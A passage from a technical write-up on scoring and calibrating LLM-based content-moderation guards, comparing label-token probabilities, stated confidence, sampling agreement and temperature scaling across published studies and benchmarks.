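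The loss therefore depends on how far the guard's usual false-positive rate is from the one the operator wants. On CovidQA, a hallucination test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a false-positive rate of 2.4% with a reasoning trace. Lowering that rate to 1% reduced recall only slightly, to 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without a trace. On the safety data, the two larger Qwen models did about as well with a trace as without one when the allowed false-positive rate was 15%.

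### Reading the label before the trace

Several methods can produce a more graded score from a reasoning guard. Researchers have tested three on safety content: reading the label before any reasoning, training the guard to write its verdict first, and training the guard to be less confident in its verdict token. Results for two others, cutting the reasoning short and having the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning, come mainly from question answering and math.

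Reading the label first takes the least compute. The operator ends the prompt with an empty reasoning section and the start of the answer, then reads the label tokens as for any other guard. This takes one forward pass, so the guard can still write a full trace afterwards. The method does better at strict thresholds in the "no trace" results above, which test it directly.

They don't include gpt-oss-safeguard, however. Its lowest reasoning setting is "low", not "off", so a forced answer with no trace may be unlike anything in its training. Skipping the trace may also hurt most when the policy is unfamiliar. In a test in *YuFeng-XGuard* where an online shop adds its own rules, Qwen3-8B caught 86% of the violations with reasoning and 32% without it. Precision was at least 99% both times, so the low recall may partly reflect too high a threshold, but the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell.

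A score from before the trace can also contradict the verdict after it. For example, a message might score 0.2 and then get an "unsafe" verdict. Chegini and colleagues propose averaging the scores from before and after the trace. If the later score is almost exactly 0 or 1, the average is above 0.5 for every message with an "unsafe" verdict and below 0.5 for every message with a "safe" one. The early score then sets the order within each group. The message above gets 0.6, while one with an early score of 0.8 and the same verdict gets 0.9.

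Averaging the two scores worked well in hallucination detection, reaching a recall of 79.2% on CovidQA, better than either score alone. On safety data, the average beat the early score by at most 1.3 points of strict recall, and for Qwen2.5 32B it was 3.1 points worse. However, its accuracy stays close to that of the better mode, and it gives operators both verdicts based on the reasoning trace and a sensible order for the review queue.

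### Cutting the trace short

A compromise is to let the model do most of its reasoning and then force an answer before it finishes. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used this method because the probability of the final answer is often saturated after a long trace. On two multiple-choice tests, the procedure was:

1. Let the model write its full trace and answer.
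2. Cut the trace at 95% of its length.
3. Give the shortened trace back to the model with a request for the answer, and read the probability of each option.
4. Rescale the probabilities with a temperature fitted on separate questions.

The resulting probability score was weak. Log-probabilities were available for seven combinations of model and test, though in some of these the score was read right after the trace instead of at 95%. In four of the seven, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the probability score did. Correctness explained a median of only 0.6% of the variation in the probability score.

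Cutting the trace at 95% of its length is probably too late, since most traces will have reached their conclusion by then. An earlier cut should give less extreme scores, but they would be based on less of the reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* reports checkpoint scores at each token on safety content and shows the probability climbing over the trace. Chegini and colleagues used these scores to study overconfidence and did not test how well the score at a given point ranks harmful content. An operator with labeled examples could try cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the length. Each cut needs only one short extra run once the full trace exists.

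### Stating confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning guard can also output its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues tested this on safety data with QwQ-32B, prompting the model for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows average recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Score | No trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Label token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

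Reasoning before the verdict worsens the score from the label token and improves the stated number, so the two perform almost equally on average. With reasoning, the stated number did better than the label-token score on three of the four sets of prompts, including 29.0% against 6.7% on OpenAI's moderation data. It did worse on all five sets of replies and caught nothing on three of them, probably because of ties at the top of the scale.

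*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state two probabilities. Before its reasoning trace, the model estimates how often it gets the question right, and after its answer, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. During training the model attempts each question several times. If six of eight attempts are correct, the target for the first estimate is 0.75 in all eight, while the target for the second is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward for each estimate p is 1 − (p − target)².

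On a set of math problems, this lowered the ECE of a 7B model by 52.5% compared with the best method that states confidence only once. Finlay and colleagues attribute the improvement to matching each number to its target. But if the number before the trace were trained on single attempts, it would also score best on average when it equals the success rate, as with Guo and colleagues' similar reward. Training on the share of correct attempts instead mainly removes noise, which still matters when each question gets only a few attempts.

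CALIBER's tests cover only math and question answering. In a guard, the first number would be the model's confidence in its verdict, which the operator could convert to a harm score only once the verdict is known. A simpler design would train the first number to predict directly whether the content is harmful.

A plain instruction can also help, as Chegini and colleagues found when they prompted models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised strict recall after a trace from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another reasoning model. The instruction in effect moves the threshold into the trace, where the model can apply it to the details of the case. Reading the label without a trace still gave better results overall, and changing the threshold this way requires running every message again.

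### Writing the verdict first

If a team wants explanations mainly for audits and appeals, the guard can write them after the verdict. YuFeng-XGuard outputs the category token first and explains it only if the operator lets the model continue. The probability of that token is an ordinary label-token score, because no earlier reasoning trace has already stated the verdict.

The cost is that the reasoning can no longer improve the verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* suggests that training on explanations still helps, by steering the model toward labels it can justify. But its training objective adds two separate terms:

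log P(label | input) + log P(explanation | label, input)

The second term rewards a good explanation for whichever label the training example has, so it can improve the guard's labels only indirectly, through the weights that both tasks share. For the same reason, the guard would probably also justify a wrong verdict, so a reviewer should read the explanation as an argument for the verdict.

Verdict-first guards can be about as accurate as guards that reason first. YuFeng-XGuard 8B had an average F1 of 82.8 on ten sets of prompts, compared with 77.2 for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. Nearly two-thirds of that gap comes from one over-refusal benchmark, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher on OpenAI's moderation data, at 80.5 compared with 72.3. On the online shop's rules, YuFeng-XGuard reached an F1 of 0.91 without reasoning first, and Qwen3-8B reached 0.92 with reasoning. So a model can learn to apply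 new rules in its first token, at least in a test built by its own developers. F1 doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated.

The same division of labor is possible with two models. OpenAI first runs smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model should assess. It also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In such a system, the score can come from the classifier, and the reasoning model only has to supply verdicts on the difficult cases.

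### Training the verdict token to be less confident

Yaldiz and colleagues keep the reasoning trace but change how the guard is trained. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning can't fix the scores because it favors some of the model's own outputs over others, and almost none of those outputs have moderate confidence. Their method uses reinforcement learning for the trace but trains the label token separately. The target probability is 1 for the chosen label when the verdict is right, and 0.5 for each label when it is wrong.

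The models were trained on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation data and tested on the rest of that data and on XSTest, which was not used in training. All figures are percentages.

| Training | 1.7B, moderation data: accuracy | ECE | 8B, moderation data: accuracy | ECE | 8B, XSTest: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no trace | 83.7 | 3.5 | 88.1 | 3.9 | 86.8 | 6.8 |
| Trace, ordinary reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 12.2 | 88.8 | 10.7 | 86.2 | 13.5 |
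| Trace, separate training of the label token | 88.6 | 8.7 | 88.5 | 7.1 | 88.7 | 6.4 |

The method lowers ECE by between a quarter and a half in these tests, with little change in accuracy or a small gain. It can't remove the overconfidence completely, because of the 0.5 target. If verdicts after a certain kind of trace are right with probability η, the average target for the label is

η × 1 + (1 − η) × 0.5 = (1 + η) / 2

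When the verdicts are right 80% of the time, the model therefore learns a confidence of 0.9, and half of the overconfidence remains. For the 8B model on the moderation data, half the error rate is 5.8 points, not far below the measured ECE of 7.1. If training had reached this optimum exactly, an operator could recover the true accuracy from the model's confidence p as 2p − 1. In practice, fitting the correction on labeled examples is safer.

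Always using the correct label as the target would remove this bias. But where most traces are wrong, the model would learn to write a verdict that contradicts its reasoning, which Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

On the moderation data, the reasoning trace raises the 1.7B model's accuracy by almost five points, which may justify the higher ECE. It raises the 8B model's accuracy by less than half a point, and the 8B model trained only on labels is better calibrated and needs much less compute. On XSTest, the 8B model with the retrained label token has better accuracy and ECE. Neither metric measures how many harmful messages that model would catch at a 1% false-positive rate, where reasoning guards lose the most recall.

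## Agreement across repeated samples

When a reasoning trace has made the label token uninformative, an operator can run the guard several times and count the verdicts. With random sampling turned on, the guard may write "unsafe" on some runs and "safe" on others. If it writes "unsafe" in k of n runs, the harm score is

h = k / n

This score is called sampling agreement. It needs only the text of the verdicts, so it works with any hosted guard that allows random sampling.

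Many papers define agreement as the share of samples that match the majority answer. This share is a verdict confidence. *CaliDist* (2026), for example, converts 12 matching answers out of 15 into a confidence of 0.8. If those 12 answers are "safe", the harm score is 0.2.

### Guards that answer at once

If the guard writes its verdict immediately, every run draws from the same label probabilities. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of p. The share k/n then estimates p with a standard error of

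SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.9, the standard error is 0.13 with five samples and 0.07 with twenty. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 900 samples, even though the forward pass for the first sample already computes p exactly. For such a guard, sampling makes sense only when the service doesn't return token probabilities.

The score is also coarse, because five samples allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A message with p = 0.9 gets five "unsafe" verdicts 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which gives it the same score that messages with p = 0.99 or 0.9999 usually get.

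Agreement across repeated samples is least reliable at low thresholds. At a threshold of 1/11, a single "unsafe" verdict out of five is enough to flag a message. This rule flags 23% of messages with p = 0.05, which should pass, and misses 33% of messages with p = 0.2, which should be flagged.

The majority share is also too high on average when n is small. At p = 0.5, the true verdict confidence is 0.5, but the average majority share is 0.69 with five samples and 0.59 with twenty. A guard whose probabilities are exactly right can therefore look overconfident when a test uses only a few samples. The share of "unsafe" verdicts doesn't have this bias.

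### What the sampling temperature changes

The sampling temperature T divides the logits before the softmax. With two labels, the chance of sampling "unsafe" is σ(gap / T), where the gap is the "unsafe" logit minus the other logit. If the guard's own probability of "unsafe" is 0.9, the share of samples labeled "unsafe" estimates 0.99 at T = 0.5, 0.96 at T = 0.7, 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2.

Top-p sampling also affects the score, because it keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.8, a two-label guard writes "unsafe" on every run once the probability of that label, before temperature is applied, exceeds about 0.75. This assumes the software applies temperature before top-p, as is usual. All messages above that threshold get a score of 1.

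*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) treats agreement as an estimate of an answer's probability under the decoding settings in use. A threshold tuned at one temperature may fail at another. In one test, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that average agreement fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, so most of the drop in agreement did not reflect a drop in accuracy.

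For a guard that answers without reasoning first, a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit is the natural choice, because it estimates the guard's own probability. For a reasoning guard, the temperature also changes which traces the guard writes, so choosing the best setting requires labeled examples. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested 5 to 30 samples and temperatures from 0 to 1.5 on models that compare two chatbot replies, and got the best calibration from ten samples at 0.7. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the best temperature for majority-vote accuracy was often near 1 with many samples and lower with few.

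At a temperature of 0, every run should give the same verdict, but hosted models sometimes give different ones. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, sent each prompt three times to general-purpose models that judged the behavior of AI agents. The rate at which two runs disagreed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Small differences in the servers' arithmetic may change the verdict when a case is nearly tied. These changes don't occur at rates that match the guard's probabilities, so counting them doesn't produce a usable harm score.

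### Averaging over reasoning traces

For a guard that reasons first, repeated runs provide information that a single run can't, because each run writes a new trace. With traces r₁ to rₙ for a message x, the estimate is

h = (1/n) Σᵢ P(unsafe | x, rᵢ)

If a guard model assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.999 after seven of ten reasoning traces and 0.001 after the other three, the average is 0.70, even though the probability from each run is close to 0 or 1.

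Counting verdicts would also give 0.70, which raises the question of whether the token probabilities add anything. Let q be the probability of "unsafe" after a given trace. The variance of a single sampled verdict has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part of the variance comes from differences between traces, and the second from randomness in the label after each trace. Reading the token probability removes only the second part. A guard that answers without a reasoning trace has only that part, so one reading gives p exactly. In the example, differences between traces account for more than 99% of the variance, so the standard error with ten traces is about 0.14 whether the operator averages probabilities or counts verdicts.

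Averaging the probabilities helps more if the operator stops the traces before they reach a conclusion. If half of the shortened traces give "unsafe" a probability of 0.8 and half give it 0.3, the standard error over ten runs is 0.08 for the average probability and 0.16 for the fraction of "unsafe" verdicts. Averaging is never less precise than counting verdicts, so it is the better choice whenever the probabilities are available. An operator can also average over reworded prompts to account for variation that comes from wording rather than sampling.

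All this assumes that the traces sometimes disagree. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 9. The average standard deviation of its rating probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without a reasoning trace and 0.039 with one. They used one greedy trace per item and did not test whether sampling several would restore the spread.

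### Does agreement match accuracy?

The clearest evidence for agreement comes from models that answer questions about images. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested four models on four tasks, with and without a reasoning trace, and drew ten samples per question. The probability of the answer tokens had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 settings without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 with reasoning. Reasoning worsened the ECE of the token probability in 13 settings and improved that of agreement in all 16.

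The table shows the ECE for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Task | Token probability, no trace | Agreement, no trace | Token probability, trace | Agreement, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.103 |
| General knowledge | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| Expert exam questions | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.336 |
| Math with figures | 0.214 | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.135 |

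An experiment with the same model supports the explanation that the trace already contains the answer, so the token probability reflects only the model's confidence in extracting it. Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the traces and recomputed the answer's probability. They scored how well this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where random order gets 0 and perfect order gets 1. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without any trace. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

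None of these tasks was moderation, and a guard's operator has less reason to sample than the 13 of 16 result suggests. Agreement was the best of the three scores, but its median ECE with reasoning was still high, at about 0.21. The token probability without a trace, which needs no sampling, was better calibrated than agreement with traces in 8 of the 16 settings, including all four on general knowledge. Agreement did best on math and exam questions, where reasoning usually made the answers more accurate. On pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, agreement also became worse at ranking its answers. If reasoning barely improves a guard's verdicts, the operator may do better to use the label's token probability before any trace is generated.

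The models that Radharapu and colleagues tested are closer to guards because they reason before giving a judgment. For gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI adapted into the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence on three of four datasets (0.098 against 0.152 on one that tests correctness). For Llama Scout, agreement had a much higher ECE on all four (0.298 against 0.160 on the same dataset). On one benchmark, agreement was too high for a Llama model and too low for a Qwen model. An operator therefore has to fit a separate correction for each guard.

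### Errors that every trace shares

More samples bring the score closer to the guard's probability of writing "unsafe", which may be far from the probability that the message is harmful. Suppose a guard fails to recognize a slang word for a drug, so every trace treats the message as harmless. Twenty samples then give twenty "safe" verdicts and a harm score of 0, and another hundred would make that wrong score look more reliable without correcting it.

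Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shows how common such errors can be on difficult questions. In this audit, 53 people in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a math competition with whole-number answers. Across models and prompts, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

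GPT-4.1 was the most overconfident. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. Its error rate over all GPQA cases was 52%, so selecting for high agreement lowered the error rate by only 4 percentage points. When prompted to reason, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate of 42% overall and 28% in the cases with high agreement.

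GPT-4.1 also repeated many of its errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though they wrote their own prompts. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate this figure. Using a second company's model may not solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of 46 shared questions wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance. Two "safe" labels from different companies' guards may therefore be weaker evidence than two independent judgments.

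The main audit did not include reasoning models, and it tested hard exam questions, so the 48% is not an estimate for guards. But the difference between the two tests suggests that agreement is harder to use as a confidence score in moderation. The correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt. One likely reason is that wrong answers to a math problem can be any of hundreds of numbers, which lowers agreement when the model can't solve it. A guard has only two labels, so all its wrong answers on a message are the same label.

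### The cost in tokens and delay

Sampling a guard ten times requires about ten short outputs if it answers directly, but far more tokens if it reasons first. In the image tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 295 reasoning tokens per general-knowledge question and 1,879 per exam question. Ten runs would take about 3,000 and 19,000 tokens, compared with one or two for a single direct answer.

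Ten runs need not take ten times as long as one, because they are independent and the server can process them in parallel. However, the score is not complete until the longest trace ends, and trace lengths vary widely. On the general-knowledge questions, the standard deviation was 408 tokens, more than the average length. The slowest of ten runs can therefore take several times as long as a typical one.

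Stopping early avoids much of this sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the answers show a consensus, which used 60% fewer samples than the full 50 with the same error rate. For a majority verdict from ten runs, an operator can stop as soon as six agree, since the remaining runs can't change the result. Stopping early saves less when the operator needs a score for ranking, because six matching verdicts are weak evidence of whether p is 0.8 or 0.99. It may be better to read the label before any reasoning and sample traces only for messages near the threshold.

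With access to the guard's internal activations, confidence can be estimated with less compute, using one trace instead of ten. Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe, a small linear model that uses the activations at the last token to predict whether the judgment is right. For Llama 70B, the probe's ECE on the correctness dataset was 0.025, compared with 0.208 for agreement. On an easier benchmark that was not in its training data, the probe's confidence scores were too low, and its ECE was 0.067, compared with 0.052 for agreement. Unlike agreement, the probe also requires labeled examples for training.

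## The methods compared on the same content

Most results so far come from studies of one or two methods, and each study uses its own models and data, so they don't show which method to choose. Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it records a label-token probability, a stated rating and sampling agreement for the same moderation decisions.

### How Safety-Flag works

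Hu took about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, with about 200 from each of seven public datasets. Five of the datasets contain chatbot replies (BeaverTails), jailbreak attempts (WildGuard), offensive Reddit dialogue (ToxiChat), statements about social groups (ToxiGen) and descriptions of immoral acts (Ethics). The other two are XSTest and Aegis. The question is the same for every item, with (A) as the answer to flag it and (B) to leave it alone.

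The labels come from the original datasets, so "flag" means something slightly different in each. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with the original labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 and 0.87 overall but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis. Hu also left out the ToxiGen statements that human raters had placed in the middle of the toxicity scale. This makes the labels cleaner but removes borderline cases, where a good harm score should be close to 0.5.

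Six general-purpose models answered in a fixed format, a letter followed by a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu took three scores from each:

- Token probability. Hu supplies the fixed opening of the answer, reads the logits for A and B at the next position, and applies two-label normalization.
- Stated confidence. This is the number after the letter, rescaled to between 0 and 1.
- Sampling agreement. The model answers five times.

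Hu uses all three as verdict confidences.

### Better calibration from one score, better ranking from another

The table shows ECE for the first two scores and AURC for all three. Lower is better throughout. A random order would get an average AURC equal to the error rate, so the difference between the error rate and a score's AURC shows how much that score adds.

| Model | Error rate | ECE: token | ECE: stated | AURC: token | AURC: stated | AURC: agreement |
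|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.322 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.464 | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

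For all six models, stated confidence is better calibrated, but token probability ranks errors best. OLMo's stated confidence, for example, has the best calibration in the table, with an ECE of 0.040, but it ranks errors hardly better than a random order does, with an AURC of 0.305 against 0.322.

Both results can hold because ECE depends on the level of the scores and AURC only on their order. Suppose a model produces 100 verdicts and 20 are wrong. The token probability is 0.9999 for 50 verdicts, 3 of them wrong, and 0.98 for the other 50, 17 of them wrong. The stated confidence is 9 out of 10 for all 100. The token probability averages 0.99 against an accuracy of 0.80, so its ECE is 0.19, while the stated confidence has an ECE of 0.10. But a team that reviews the 50 verdicts with the lower token probability finds 17 of the 20 errors. The stated confidence can't rank the verdicts, so a team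 using it would have to pick 50 at random and would find about 10 errors.

Something similar probably happened with Gemma. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy in every bin, its token probability averaged 0.995 (its accuracy of 0.827 plus its calibration error of 0.168), and its stated confidence averaged about 0.93. A ten-point scale can't express 0.999, which keeps the stated numbers closer to the accuracy whether or not the model gives lower confidence to its wrong verdicts.

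Agreement did so badly because five samples nearly always match when token probabilities are this close to 1. Most items are therefore tied at full agreement.

For OLMo, the error rate left after review also depends on how the operator picks cases. When people reviewed the least confident half of all items, the error rate on the rest was 24.7%, compared with 19.3% when they reviewed the least confident half of each dataset. For Gemma, the difference was one percentage point. The same OLMo score seems to correspond to different chances of error on different kinds of content, so an operator with several sources of traffic might give each its own review quota.

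### What one fitted temperature changes

Stated confidence loses most of its calibration advantage once an operator has labeled data. In each of 20 random splits, Hu fitted one temperature T per model on half of the items, choosing the value with the lowest NLL, and tested it on the other half. The corrected harm score is σ(gap / T). The formula is the same as for a sampling temperature, but the operator applies it to the recorded score after the verdict.

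Gemma's fitted temperature averaged 6.2. At that temperature, a verdict with a token probability of 0.9999 has its logit gap divided from 9.2 to 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.82. A probability of 0.98 becomes 0.65. The scaling doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so the AURC stays the same.

| Model | Fitted temperature | Token ECE after scaling | Stated ECE, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
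| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.035 | 0.166 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.118 | 0.189 |

After correction with labels, the token score is better calibrated than the stated confidence for five of the six models. The comparison is a little unfair because the stated confidence gets no such correction. An operator could also correct the stated ratings by counting how often the verdicts at each of the ten levels are right. Both scores might then have a low ECE, and the choice would depend on ranking, where the token score does better. Without labels, the stated number is safer to read as a probability, at least for models like these.

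Llama's error stays high because the model, besides being overconfident, flags 85% of harmless items. Dividing the gap by a temperature moves every score toward 0.5 but never across it, so those items stay flagged. Adding a constant to the gap as well could correct the lean toward "flag", but it would change some verdicts.

### A reasoning model with better scores

One of Hu's three reference models complicates the case against scores read after a reasoning trace. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Hu reads its token probability after the trace, and its ECE is 0.109, compared with 0.368 for Llama 3.1 8B.

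Much of that improvement comes from better verdicts, since accuracy rose from 53.6% to 81.5%. But accuracy doesn't explain all of it. When a model is nearly certain of every label, as in the models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested, the ECE is close to the error rate. Here the ECE is 0.109 and the error rate 0.185, so a fair number of verdicts must have had moderate confidence. AURC fell from 0.300 to 0.121, but the ranking of errors hardly improved, because both values are about 35% below what a random order would give at the same accuracy.

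This result comes from a single run of one model, and the comparison varies the training as well as the reasoning. Hu also didn't measure recall at a strict false-positive rate, where reasoning guards do worst. Still, the result shows that a trace doesn't always spoil the score. An operator can check a particular guard by plotting its scores after the trace to see whether they are all at 0 or 1.

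### Dedicated guards and other limits

For an operator of a dedicated guard, the main gap is that Hu compared the three scores only on general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis (a guard that shares its name with a dataset) have token scores and nothing else. On six of the datasets, without Ethics, these were better calibrated than the general-purpose average of 0.205:

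| Guard | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 0.174 |

Aegis and WildGuard have an advantage because their training data overlaps with the datasets of the same names. Where Hu found no such overlap, the guards' ECE averaged 0.13. I would guess that stated confidence does worse on guards than on general-purpose models, because many guards write only a label.

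The data are in English and single-turn, and half of the examples are harmful, so both the fitted temperatures and the ECE values would change on ordinary traffic. Hu used one prompt for the main comparison, and swapping the letters A and B reversed the direction of some models' errors.

### Combining the scores

An operator with enough labels can combine several scores. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a moderation verdict is right, so that people review only the doubtful verdicts.

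The first model writes one digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if the evidence is insufficient, or 3 if the policy doesn't settle the case. It also states a confidence from 0 to 100. The second model is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Its inputs include:

- the highest label probability and its lead over the next one
- the entropy of the label probabilities, which is high when they are spread out
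- the stated confidence, as a number and as a band from very low to very high
- whether the first model wrote 2 or 3.

Bachar and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They tested seven of those models on 1,680 texts from OpenAI's moderation set, with a separate verdict for each text and category. They left out guards such as Llama Guard because the guards' categories didn't match the video policy.

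On the texts, the combined score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than any single token measure for all seven models, but the gain varied a lot. AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On the videos, the results were mixed, and AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.752 to 0.683.

The most favorable case for the combined score is GPT-4o mini on the texts, where 150 verdicts were wrong. The best single measure sent 331 verdicts to reviewers, and the combined score sent 148. The published F1 values imply that about 117 of the 331 and about 105 of the 148 were wrong, so the combined score caught nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews.

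Bachar and colleagues report that this lowered the cost from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. These amounts overstate the saving. Their formula charges for each error that gets through and also subtracts the same amount for each error caught, which counts one benefit twice. They set the price of a review at about 0.64 of the price of a missed error. Counting each cost once, with a missed error as the unit, gives:

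| Approach | Missed errors | Reviews | Total cost, review = 0.64 | Total cost, review = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Best single measure | 33 | 331 | 245 | 66 |
| Combined score | 45 | 148 | 140 | 60 |

With expensive reviews, the combined score easily beats the single measure but saves only about 7% compared with having no reviewers. The saving is small because a review this expensive lowers the expected cost only when the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. With cheap reviews, either score saves more than half the cost, and the second model adds little. The last column uses the same thresholds, although an operator with cheap reviews would lower them and send more cases to people.

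To see which inputs mattered, Bachar and colleagues removed one group at a time. For most models, removing the token measures raised costs on the texts the most. Removing the stated confidence raised them by roughly 5% to 15%. The sizes of these increases depend on the same cost formula, but their order fits Hu's results: the token probability carries most of the information about errors, and the stated confidence adds a little. The "inconclusive" labels noticeably helped two Gemini models. They are also useful in practice, since a case marked 3 can go to whoever writes the policy.

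The second model needs about 3,500 labeled training examples for the texts. Bachar and colleagues also tried prompting for step-by-step reasoning but left it out of the results because it raised confidence and worsened calibration.

### When the measurement picks the winner

Other studies disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better, perhaps partly because they read the token probability differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and read the answer's probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer and asked for a confidence.

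| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than the token score with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. The winner changed by more than chance could explain in 8 of the 20 combinations on AUROC, and also in 8 on ECE. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Most of the shift came from the instruction, since even a prompt that asked only for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, made the two scores almost equal on AUROC.

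ECE is also low for any score that happens to lie near the model's accuracy. This may partly explain the low ECE of stated confidence in Safety-Flag, where ratings are near 0.9 and the models are right about 80% to 85% of the time.

Hu's ranking result looks more robust. Kim and Kang repeated the test on two datasets with lettered options, which are much closer than free text to a choice between "flag" and "do not flag". On those datasets, which score had the better AUROC never changed. ECE moved by less than 0.06 for four of the models, but by 0.15 and 0.34 for Qwen3.5 9B. Hu also reads the probability in the same prompt that produced the verdict, as an operator would.

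A temperature correction fitted in one context didn't work in the other, so an operator who changes the prompt has to refit it. Kim and Kang also had models rate answers that someone else had supplied. The models' stated confidence averaged only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones, and it was identical in 46% of pairs. This suggests that using one model to rate another guard's verdicts may work poorly.

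### Models that hide their probabilities

The best-ranking score isn't available for many hosted models. Hu's results for GPT-5.4 mini include its verdicts and stated confidence but no token score, because the service didn't return the probabilities. Microsoft says that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, don't support log-probabilities. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

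Some later models returned token probabilities anyway, though not reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidate tokens. GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the written token but gave a server error when a user requested two or more candidates. GPT-5.4 first failed in the same way and later returned 20 candidates, while a request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A threshold that depends on these probabilities could suddenly become unusable.

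At least two of those requests turned reasoning off. According to OpenAI, newer models including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject that setting, so this method probably won't work on them. Microsoft also lists sampling temperature as unsupported, so an operator can still run such a model several times and count the verdicts, but can't adjust how much they vary. The cheapest remaining option is a stated rating. Open-weight guards don't have these restrictions.

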